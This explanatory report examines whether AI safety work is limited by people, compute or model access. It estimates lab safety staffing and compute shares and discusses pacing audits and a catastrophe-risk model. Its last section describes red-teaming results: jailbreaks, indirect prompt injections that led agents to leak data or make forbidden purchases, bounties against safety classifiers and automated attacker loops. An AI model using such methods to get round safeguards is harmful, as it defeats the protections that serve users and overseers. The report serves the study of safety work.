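# Which AI safety work scales with staff and which scales with compute

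## What does it mean for safety work to be limited by people, compute or access?

AI safety work is the research and daily labour meant to keep AI models from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or the models' own behaviour. Much of it happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Government institutes, universities and small nonprofits also do it, often on models that someone else built.

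Safety work comes in six main kinds. Red teamers try to make a model or its safeguards fail, so they can find flaws before others do. Evaluators run structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. Alignment researchers look for ways to make models reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Policy enforcement teams write the rules for using a model, detect violations and act on them. Incident responders detect, investigate, contain and fix failures and misuse.

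All six draw on three inputs: people, compute and model access. People are usually measured by headcount in full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. Compute is computing power, measured in chip-hours or in the money paid for them. Safety teams use it to run the models they test, train small experimental models, and run classifiers (models that label content, for example as allowed or forbidden) over users' traffic. Model access is whatever the lab lets a tester use, from the public chat product up to the model's parameters and the company's internal records.

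### The doubling test

A bottleneck is the input that would raise output most if it were increased while the others stayed fixed. Comparing the effects of doubling each input alone shows which one it is. If a team of four evaluators runs tests overnight and then spends two weeks reading the transcripts, doubling the chips would save a few hours, while doubling the number of readers would save about a week. People are therefore the bottleneck, even if the chips cost more than the salaries.

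The test ranks inputs by how much doubling each one adds. Doubling a staff of four and doubling a large computing cluster cost very different amounts, so a team deciding how to spend its budget also has to consider what each input adds per dollar.

Economists put the same idea into a production function, a formula that takes the quantity of each input and returns the output. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies one to AI research:

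progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Progress needs both researchers, who come up with ideas and write the code to test them, and compute to run the tests. Under this formula, doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, while doubling compute alone multiplies it by 2^0.45, or about 1.37. Labour is therefore slightly more of a bottleneck than compute. Doubling both doubles progress, because the exponents add up to one. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, writes that compute is currently tripling every year, which on its own would multiply progress by about 1.64.

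The exponents are a judgement, not a measurement. Tadepalli took them from Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed them in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about the effect of one Anthropic model on the company's own research. Greenblatt also finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order, and the choice decides which input comes out as the bottleneck:

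| Exponents (labour / compute) | Double labour | Double compute | Triple compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 1.46 | 1.37 | 1.64 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 1.62 | 1.23 | 1.39 |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 1.23 | 1.62 | 2.16 |

Greenblatt's labour term stands for existing employees working faster at everything from meetings to coding, not for additional staff. He thinks growing the company by the same factor, with people of similar skill, is much less useful. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly argues that ten people working together achieve less than ten times what one of them would achieve alone in the same hour. So 1.46 is too high for a doubling of headcount. Because the two central figures are so close, the size of the overestimate could change which option is better. If twice the staff achieves less than the same staff working about 1.76 times as fast, doubling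 compute is better.

All of this describes capability research, the work of making models more powerful. The exponents don't measure safety work, and there is no good reason to expect one pair to fit all six kinds of it. An alignment team that trains dozens of experimental models is much like a capability team, but a policy team that decides whether a user's appeal has merit is not.

The word "alone" in the test is also easy to overlook when the evidence comes from a real organisation, where inputs tend to grow together. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed most of the company's recent speed-up, perhaps 80%, to AI itself. Tadepalli objects that when a lab's researchers become faster, the lab has a strong incentive to give them more compute to match, and calculates that AI's share falls below half after allowing for this. A safety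 team that doubled its staff and its chips in the same year would have the same difficulty explaining why it published more.

### Substitutes and complements

The formula above, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, assumes that labour and compute can replace each other to a middling degree. Kwa illustrates the two extremes with shoes and spreads. Left and right shoes are complements: more left shoes are of little use without more right ones. Butter and margarine are substitutes, and more of either will do. A more general formula, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), covers the whole range:

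output = [β × labour^ρ + (1 − β) × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here β is the weight on labour, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0 the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and as σ grows very large the inputs approach perfect substitutes, like butter and margarine.

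σ hardly matters for small changes in labour but matters a great deal for large ones. With β at 0.55 and both inputs starting at one unit, doubling labour multiplies output by 1.38 at σ = 0.5, by 1.46 at σ = 1 and by 1.55 for perfect substitutes. Ten times the labour multiplies output by about 2.0, 3.5 and 6.0 respectively. At σ = 0.5, no amount of labour can raise output beyond 2.2 times its starting level unless compute grows too.

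Researchers disagree about which case holds for AI research. According to Tom's Hardware, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought thinks compute shortages might not slow an AI-driven burst of software progress until its late stages. The research group Epoch AI counters, in the same report, that if the two inputs are complements, such a burst stalls when it reaches the limit of available compute. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that AI research probably allows more substitution between the inputs than standard economic estimates suggest.

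The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected limited compute for experiments to hold back progress even if thinking became abundant. But they also thought AI labour could get significantly more insight from a fixed stock of chips by designing better experiments, running them at smaller scale and choosing projects that need few large runs. A safety team short of chips can substitute labour for compute in the same ways, up to a point.

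### When agents count as labour

Tadepalli's labour term covers research labour "whether AI or human". An agent, meaning an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, can write the code for an experiment, run it and read the results. Because agents run on chips, a lab can use compute both for experiments and for the labour that plans them, which makes "more staff" harder to distinguish from "more compute".

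If people did all the labour, doubling the compute would produce 1.37 times the progress. If agents did all of it, and a lab doubled the chips for both agents and experiments, progress would double. This extreme case assumes that twice as many agents do twice as much useful work, which is doubtful for the same reason it is with people. Real teams fall somewhere between these two cases, though Anthropic has already had agents design and run the experiments on one alignment problem.

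Better models also change how much an hour of human work yields. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. Each participant used one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group took roughly 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot was small, and its task had a clear score. Much safety work has no such score, and someone must first decide what a good result would be.

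### Amdahl's law

That remaining human part sets a limit of its own. In computing, Amdahl's law states that the parts of a process that do not get faster cap the speed of the whole. If h is the share of a task that stays at human speed, and the rest becomes s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a task takes ten hours, three of which are human judgement that can't be sped up. If more compute makes the other seven hours of work ten times faster, the task takes 3.7 hours, which is 2.7 times as fast. If it makes that work a hundred times faster, the task takes 3.07 hours, nearly all of it judgement. Even unlimited compute would leave the three hours of judgement, so a task that is 30% human judgement can never run more than about 3.3 times as fast.

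The law limits how quickly a team can finish one task, and hiring doesn't change that limit, but a second person can take the next task in the queue. Once machines do the other seven hours of work almost instantly, doubling the staff doubles the number of tasks a team completes in a week, while doubling the compute adds almost nothing. Cheap compute therefore turns work that once needed both inputs into work limited only by people.

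Anthropic reported running into this in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The company wrote that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, most of it written by its model Claude, and that human code review "has become a new bottleneck". It had added an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change. In a review of past failures of its claude.ai service, the company found that the automated reviewer would have caught, before release, roughly a third of the bugs that caused them.

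By October the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gone further and was looking for the least human review time that would not raise the number of incidents or of changes it had to undo, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026). Automated checks and AI reviews come first, and whether a human must approve a change depends on its risk, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026). So the 30% in the example is partly a choice. A team can shrink the human share by leaving more of the judgement to machines, if it accepts the risk that they judge badly. With product code, crashes and complaints show fairly soon that a team has cut human review too far, but a missed flaw in a safety test may stay hidden for much longer.

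The eightfold figure also gives a rough check on how strict such limits are. Kwa supposes that coding once took half of a researcher's time. If each unit of code required a fixed amount of the researcher's other work, even instant coding could at most double code output, because researchers would have only twice as much time for that other work. Code output rose eightfold, so the ratio isn't fixed, unless much of the new code is padding or of little use. Kwa thinks some of it is, and estimates that coding agents have multiplied researchers' output by around 2.5. Others at METR disagree with the analysis, and Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

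### Access as a gate

Nobody can double access in the way they can double a staff or a cluster. It comes in levels, and the equivalent question is what the next level up would add. In rough order, from least to most:

1. The public product. A tester types into the same application as any customer, with all the lab's safeguards running.
2. The programming interface. The tester's own software sends requests to the model, thousands at a time if need be, and controls more of the settings.
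3. A version without safeguards. The lab switches off the classifiers that block dangerous answers, or supplies a model that it has not trained to refuse.
4. Fine-tuning. The tester trains the model further on chosen examples, to see how easily its behaviour changes or whether it has abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out.
5. The weights. These are the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. With them a tester can run the model on other machines, read its internal computations and alter them.
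6. Internal records, such as training data, logs of how staff and agents use the model, incident reports and accounts of how the lab spends its compute.

The order is not strict, since a lab may open its records to an auditor who has no access to the weights. Few outsiders have access near the top of it. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that it planned to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

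Access differs from people and compute because adding more of either doesn't help when the necessary access is missing. In the production function, access would multiply everything else, and it would equal zero when the tester lacks what the question requires. For example, an outside team that has only the programming interface to a closed model can't read the model's internal computations, no matter how many researchers it hires or chips it rents. It can study an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, but then it learns about a different and usually less capable model.

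Access is often partial. A red teamer using the public product can find out what an ordinary user could make the model do. But when the model refuses a dangerous request, the tester may be unable to tell whether it lacks the ability or a safeguard stopped it, and more attempts of the same kind may not answer that question.

A tester with money can hire people and rent chips, but needs the lab's consent to access a closed model, and the lab can withdraw that consent. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that during METR's assessment of Anthropic, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

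## How many people and how much compute do the labs give to safety?

Outsiders can judge how much a lab invests in safety by two numbers, the share of its staff who work on safety and the share of its compute that goes to it, which METR meant to check. The available estimates are low, at about 3% of employees at four frontier labs and about 6% of research compute at Anthropic in one week of July 2026. Using another reasonable definition of safety work can change either estimate several-fold.

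### Counting staff

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a March column for Bloomberg, Parmy Olson (2026) gives a "rough estimate" of safety staffing at the leading AI companies. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an online summary of the column, reports that she counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves some 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Mentat describes the counting method as undisclosed and notes that a count of "safety staff" could include or omit people in alignment research, red teaming, policy, or trust and safety, which are different jobs.

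A September 2025 tally of the whole field has very different numbers for the same companies. Its compiler searched for safety organisations with an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people each employed. The tally has about 620 full-time equivalents in technical safety work at 68 active organisations, including 15 at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. It does not include xAI. A separate list of governance staff has another ten people each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

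The two counts for OpenAI probably differ thirteenfold because they cover different jobs, since six months of hiring can't plausibly explain a gap that large. A narrow count might include only researchers who publish on alignment, while a broad one might also include the people who test products before release, write usage rules and investigate abuse. The counts also treat part-time work differently, as Olson counted only full-time staff and the tally counted full-time equivalents.

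Replacing the tally's 85 with Olson's 373 for the same four companies would raise the worldwide total of technical safety staff from 620 to about 910, and the companies' share of it from one seventh to two fifths. Even that total would probably be too low. Academics who commented on the tally objected that it missed researchers who work on safety at institutions that don't describe themselves as safety organizations.

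The 3.4% is also a share of everyone the four companies employ, from researchers to salespeople. If half of them did research, the same 373 people would make up nearly 7% of research staff. The share can fall even if no safety staff leave. Mentat notes that three days after the column appeared, news came out that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce during 2026. If OpenAI did that and kept its safety staff at 200, their share of the company would nearly halve.

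Better counts would not be hard to make. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026) describe researcher headcount and the distribution of compute as relatively straightforward for companies to track, and think outsiders could start estimating both from public sources. A useful headcount disclosure would list each kind of safety work separately and state how the company counts people who split their time.

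### Anthropic's 6%

For compute, at least, a lab has published its own figure. Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure, which also announced its plan for embedded evaluators, gave measurements of how much of its AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic included compute partly because outsiders can check it, calling it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

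From July 13 to 20, 2026, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development (R&D) went to safety research, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure. Within the R&D that AI itself carried out, safety's share was about 12%. The gap would make sense if safety researchers use agents heavily but seldom need large training runs.

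According to 凤凰网, Anthropic called its figures conservative because they exclude work that advances both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers. Anthropic also noted that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute is a poor measure of total effort.

The 6% figure's denominator also excludes the compute that serves customers. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from Anthropic's share-offering documents that paying customers account for at most 27% to 38% of its compute spending. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving them. If all the rest were R&D, safety research would use about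 4% of Anthropic's total compute.

A single week is also a small sample. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute for research in a normal week, 6 of them for safety. If it then starts a training run that needs another 50 units, the safety share drops to 4%, even though the lab hasn't cut any safety experiments. Data from several weeks would show whether the July week was typical.

Still, 4% of a frontier lab's compute costs a lot. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If two thirds of that went to R&D and the July week was typical, safety research used about $400 million of it. Even split among all 373 people in Olson's count, most of whom work for other companies, that would be more than $1 million of compute per person in three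 months.

Compute spending per safety researcher is probably rising quickly. The 2025 tally found technical safety staff growing by about 21% a year, while You finds Anthropic's compute spending growing fourfold a year. Over two years, those rates would multiply staff by about 1.5 and spending by 16. If safety's share of the compute stayed constant, each researcher would have roughly eleven times as much to spend. The staff figure covers the whole field and the spending figure covers one company, but the rates are so far apart that a closer match would be unlikely to reverse the result. A lab that keeps its safety share steady can therefore end up with too few people who know how to use the compute.

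### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how to align AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had already secured to this work, to be used over the four years.

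The words "to date" made the pledge much smaller than it sounds, because they limited it to a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. By You's estimate, the company's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If the compute secured by mid-2023 equalled one year's use at the time, and use then tripled annually, OpenAI would use 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 times that amount over four years. The pledged 20% of the original amount would be 0.5% of the four-year total. Spread evenly, it would fall from 5% of the company's compute in the first year to below 0.2% in the fourth.

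Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team before it could use the compute it had been promised, moving the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised amount and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. In October 2024, Miles Brundage, the head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left, and OpenAI disbanded that team too. It had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for far more capable AI.

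Dissolving a team doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people doing safety work, since they may continue elsewhere in the company, but it does remove the budget holder. Once no team had a claim to the 20%, outsiders had no obvious way to tell whether other safety projects were using it.

### What counts as safety compute?

A pledge of this kind is hard to check even when the team survives, because much research serves two purposes. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably lowers the risk that it does something its users never wanted, but it also makes the model a better product and more useful for building the next one. If such work took up 20% of a lab's research compute and work done only for safety took up 6%, the lab could report a safety share of 6% or 26%, depending on whether it counted the dual-purpose work.

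Two proposals from November 2026 deal with the problem by defining the compute that makes models more capable, leaving safety research in the remainder. Both are meant for "pacing", the deliberate slowing of frontier AI, which requires limiting that compute.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three conditions for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers must slow AI progress substantially. The restriction must still work when companies rename or rearrange their work to avoid it. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three conditions but leave no room for safety research, so they exempt some narrow kinds of safety work and product development. They suggest withdrawing those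 exemptions if people can't apply them consistently.

They would also rather label harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work pass as harmless, and they hardly care how low-compute activities are labelled. This is sensible for a speed limit, but it makes the remainder a poor measure of safety effort. A small theoretical project that changes how a lab trains its models would barely count, and a large safety experiment that also helps capabilities would be counted as capabilities.

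Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how a lab could produce such figures and how others could check them:

1. The lab logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the owner, and the code and data or the model involved.
2. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. Anything that improves capabilities at all counts as capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The lab converts different chips into a common unit and estimates how much of its compute is idle.
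3. The lab publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of, for example, 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be drawn.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The percentages below come from an example Dean and Larsen made up to show what a lab might disclose before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

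| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D, including customer traffic reused for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers, other traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The invented lab could honestly report several different safety shares. Before the change, non-capabilities R&D is 4% of all compute, or 8% with the classifiers added. It is also about 6% of R&D compute, leaving out the reused customer traffic, and a share of R&D compute is the kind Anthropic reported. With the change, non-capabilities R&D's share of all compute rises less than threefold, but its share of R&D compute rises about sixfold, to more than a third, mainly because capabilities research has shrunk. A lab could get much of the rise in the R&D share by moving chips from capabilities research to customers, without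 giving its safety researchers any more compute.

The authors expect companies to try to evade the scheme, for example by running work on outside compute or misclassifying capabilities research. They think stronger audits could hold the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6 percentage points of the lab's total compute, the uncertainty is larger than the entire 4% for non-capabilities R&D in their example. The audit could catch a lab that secretly devotes half its chips to capabilities, but it couldn't detect a doubling of safety research. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

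### Gan's model of a larger safety share

Gan's paper is an attempt to calculate how much catastrophic risk a lab would remove if it could measure its safety compute and decided to increase it, and whether the extra compute should come from customers or from capabilities research.

The model covers one lab over an 18-month "takeoff period", from the point when AI can take over the lab's coding to the point when it outperforms top human experts. The lab's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, 50% of it goes to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The model assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe during the period, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan takes that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the upper end of a range. He repeats the calculation with 25% and presents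 neither figure as an estimate of the real risk.

The danger in any month depends on how capable the models are, how fast they are improving, and how much safety researchers have learned:

monthly hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

State risk is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, so it builds up with time. Step risk is the danger of training a more capable model, and it doesn't depend on how fast that happens. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and raising it by 0.69 halves all later hazard. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a probability of 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

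Safety compute enters through the speed at which S grows:

monthly growth of S = 0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)]

The first half inside the brackets is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a lab finds out by studying models already in use. The other half does need it, with diminishing returns, so that four times the compute only doubles that half. How much learning comes free is an assumption, and it largely determines what extra chips are worth. This table gives the speed of learning, relative to its speed at a 5% share, for Gan's assumption and two alternatives:

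| Safety share of compute | No free learning | Half free (Gan) | Nine tenths free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.41 | 1.21 | 1.04 |
| 14.8% | 1.72 | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.10 |

The 14.8% row shows the largest constant share that compute taken from customers can support under Gan's main rule, which lets customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff period. The lab nearly triples its safety compute and learns 36% faster. Gan gets a better result by using more of the safety compute early, because knowledge gained in the first months reduces the danger in all later months, and customers value the chips more as models improve. With this timing, and without cutting capabilities research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the lower-risk case. In both cases, this removes a little under half of the cumulative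 hazard.

A modest change in learning has such a large effect only because of the 0.086. Gan chose that number to match another judgement by the AI Futures Project, that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety work continuing, would cut the probability from 75% to 40%. At that value, one year of safety research at the original 5% share removes about 64% of all later hazard. Gan acknowledges that this reading of the pause makes safety research productive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, says that nobody has measured that productivity in units of hazard. If a year of safety work removed only 10% of later hazard, learning 36% faster would change little.

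The model is more useful for comparing sources of compute. Taking chips from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also delays better models for customers and the point at which the research ends and frees its chips. In the main case, a lab loses less by taking compute from customers if they can use more than about 63.5% of its compute after the takeoff period. Otherwise, capabilities research should contribute as well. The answer also changes if the lab already uses more than about 64% of its compute for research. Gan interprets Anthropic's accounts as showing that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, which would mean that Anthropic loses less by taking compute from capabilities research. With the 11.5% budget, though, the choice hardly affects the risk. Under the best rule Gan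 tested that also cuts capabilities research, the risk is less than one percentage point lower than under the rule that takes compute only from customers.

The model does not include people. It assumes that someone, or some agent, can turn three times the chips into useful experiments. Its allowance for diminishing returns may cover part of this, since nearly three times the compute speeds up learning by only 36%. But the speedup could be much smaller at a lab already limited by its number of safety researchers. The basic version also assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date as AI models become more capable, and that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. The model's regulator can see every use of compute and enforce the split, which looks optimistic given the evasions Dean and Larsen list.

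### Quality and authority

Labs with more safety staff do not reliably get better marks for safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. In the July 2026 edition, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI failed. xAI's grade is consistent with its having only two or three safety staff. But if Mentat's figures are right, OpenAI had more safety staff than Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, yet it scored below Anthropic and the same as Google DeepMind. The institute also found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments, which a lab can do without cutting its safety staff.

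Teams of the same size can also get very different amounts done. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI tools speed up safety teams as much as other teams. They suspect safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour. A safety team could run twice as many experiments and still not know whether its models had become safer.

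A safety team's authority is separate from its staff and compute. A team with a tenth of a lab's staff and chips may find a serious flaw and still have no power to delay the release. That power depends on who decides on the release and who can overrule them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its planned share offering, contains part of this information for one company. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects the majority of the board. On most other shareholder votes, a company formed by the founders will hold 50.1% of the voting power.

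Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He reads the filing as a sign that Anthropic will admit the embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow capabilities research only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic expects its compute figures to change if labs coordinate on pacing, so the compute its safety researchers get may depend partly on decisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

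## Does red teaming need more testers or more compute?

A lab can red-team a model in three main ways. It can hire experts to attack the model, invite the public to do so through a contest or bug bounty (which pays for each serious flaw found), or have other AI models attack it. With more compute, a lab can make more attempts at a kind of attack that someone has already specified, and automated methods have outperformed people at this in several comparisons. More testers help mainly when nobody yet knows what to look for, or when someone has to decide how serious a failure is.

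Most published results concern jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across a set of forbidden questions. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction planted in an email, file or web page that makes an agent act against its user's wishes.

### Panels of experts

Labs hire outside experts partly to find problems that their own staff didn't anticipate. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives an example from GPT-4o, whose speech feature sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. An automated attacker built to look for forbidden text would have missed this, however many attempts it made.

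A new tester adds most by bringing knowledge, a language or a background that the rest of the panel lacks, which is why some organisers recruit widely. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US pilot in late 2024 that enrolled 457 people to test three models, and a Singapore-led challenge on bias across nine countries and languages. A speaker of a tenth language could add more to the Singapore-led challenge than another English speaker, who would mostly repeat others' tests.

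Extra compute does little for a panel that works by hand, because the model already replies quickly and the limit is the time experts need to read each answer and think of another approach. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, compares this time for two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The Institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model, using a flaw that was already public. For the later model, they needed more than seven hours and had to discover a new flaw. At those speeds, one more expert working a 35-hour week could check about 210 models as weak as the earlier one, or five as strong as the later one.

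These figures come from one of the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the Institute, puts the time at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Institute attributes such differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences, and found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. It also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The rising times therefore show that some models have become harder to attack, but not that any model would withstand an expert working for a day.

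Strong safeguards also make red teaming harder to finish before a release. OpenAI says that in May 2025 the Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse on an ongoing basis rather than for a single launch.

### Contests and bounties

Contests bring in far more people than any panel. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran one on AI agents, with sponsorship from several labs. Participants tried to make the agents break their rules in 44 simulated situations, for example by leaking private data or making a forbidden purchase. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people took part and that more than 62,000 of their about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models succeeded.

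That works out at roughly 900 attempts per person, of which one in 29 succeeded. The prize pool of $171,800 comes to less than $3 per success, but this excludes the organisers' time, the compute for running the models, and the unpaid hours of everyone who won little or nothing.

Gray Swan later ran a contest for indirect prompt injections in which attacks also had to leave no sign of themselves in the agent's final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes against 13 models, for $40,000 in prizes. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so twice as many participants would probably have produced about twice as many successes.

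However, many successes were variations on the same attack, and a few skilled people had an outsized effect on the results. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the most widely effective family, which worked in 21 of the 41 situations and against nine models. The main reason to recruit another tester is the small chance that they will be someone like that. A larger contest is one way to find such people when nobody can identify them in advance.

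Researchers can then use compute to try the attacks testers find on more models. Dziemian and colleagues chose 2,679 successful attacks and reran them against 15 models, including two that had not been in the contest. This took about 39,000 runs, but human testers had to invent each attack only once. The set needs refreshing because defences and attacks both change. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the contest between late 2025 and August 2026.

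Bounties for universal jailbreaks produce far fewer results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests of Anthropic's classifiers, which are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, with up to $15,000 on offer, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. In a public demonstration the following February, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The tests used different versions of the system and different numbers of questions, so they don't show that the classifiers got worse. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announces a later Anthropic bounty of up to $25,000 for each universal jailbreak found in an unreleased version.

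*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four of Anthropic's systems. It counts a flaw as high-risk if it yields answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each scored as at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| Classifier system | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
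| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Newest version, for commercial use | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The newest system looks the strongest, but one flaw is too few to be sure. If it were no better than the two-stage version, 198,000 attempts would still find only 1.7 high-risk flaws on average, and one or none about half the time. As safeguards improve, it takes more testing to show that the next one is better.

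Those attempts took about 1,736 hours, close to a working year for one person, so at that rate an additional full-time tester would find about one high-risk flaw a year. But whoever found the flaw needed only 30 hours, so the average is a poor guide to what a particular person could do. Cunningham and colleagues also note that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system, where 569,000 bounty attempts had produced none. They needed substantial effort and automated tools, which suggests that skilled people with compute can achieve more than a crowd working by hand.

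### Automated attackers

In automated red teaming, an attacking model writes an attack, the target responds, a judge scores the response, and the attacker uses the score to try again. The amount of compute determines how many times this loop can run, because every step uses chips and none has to wait for a person.

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes using the model GPT-4T to brainstorm goals for attackers. It also notes that early automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. More compute would mostly have produced more of the same failures.

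Automated red teaming has improved a great deal. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios, while human red teamers succeeded in 13%, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites an earlier comparison, covering 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants over 30 challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems.

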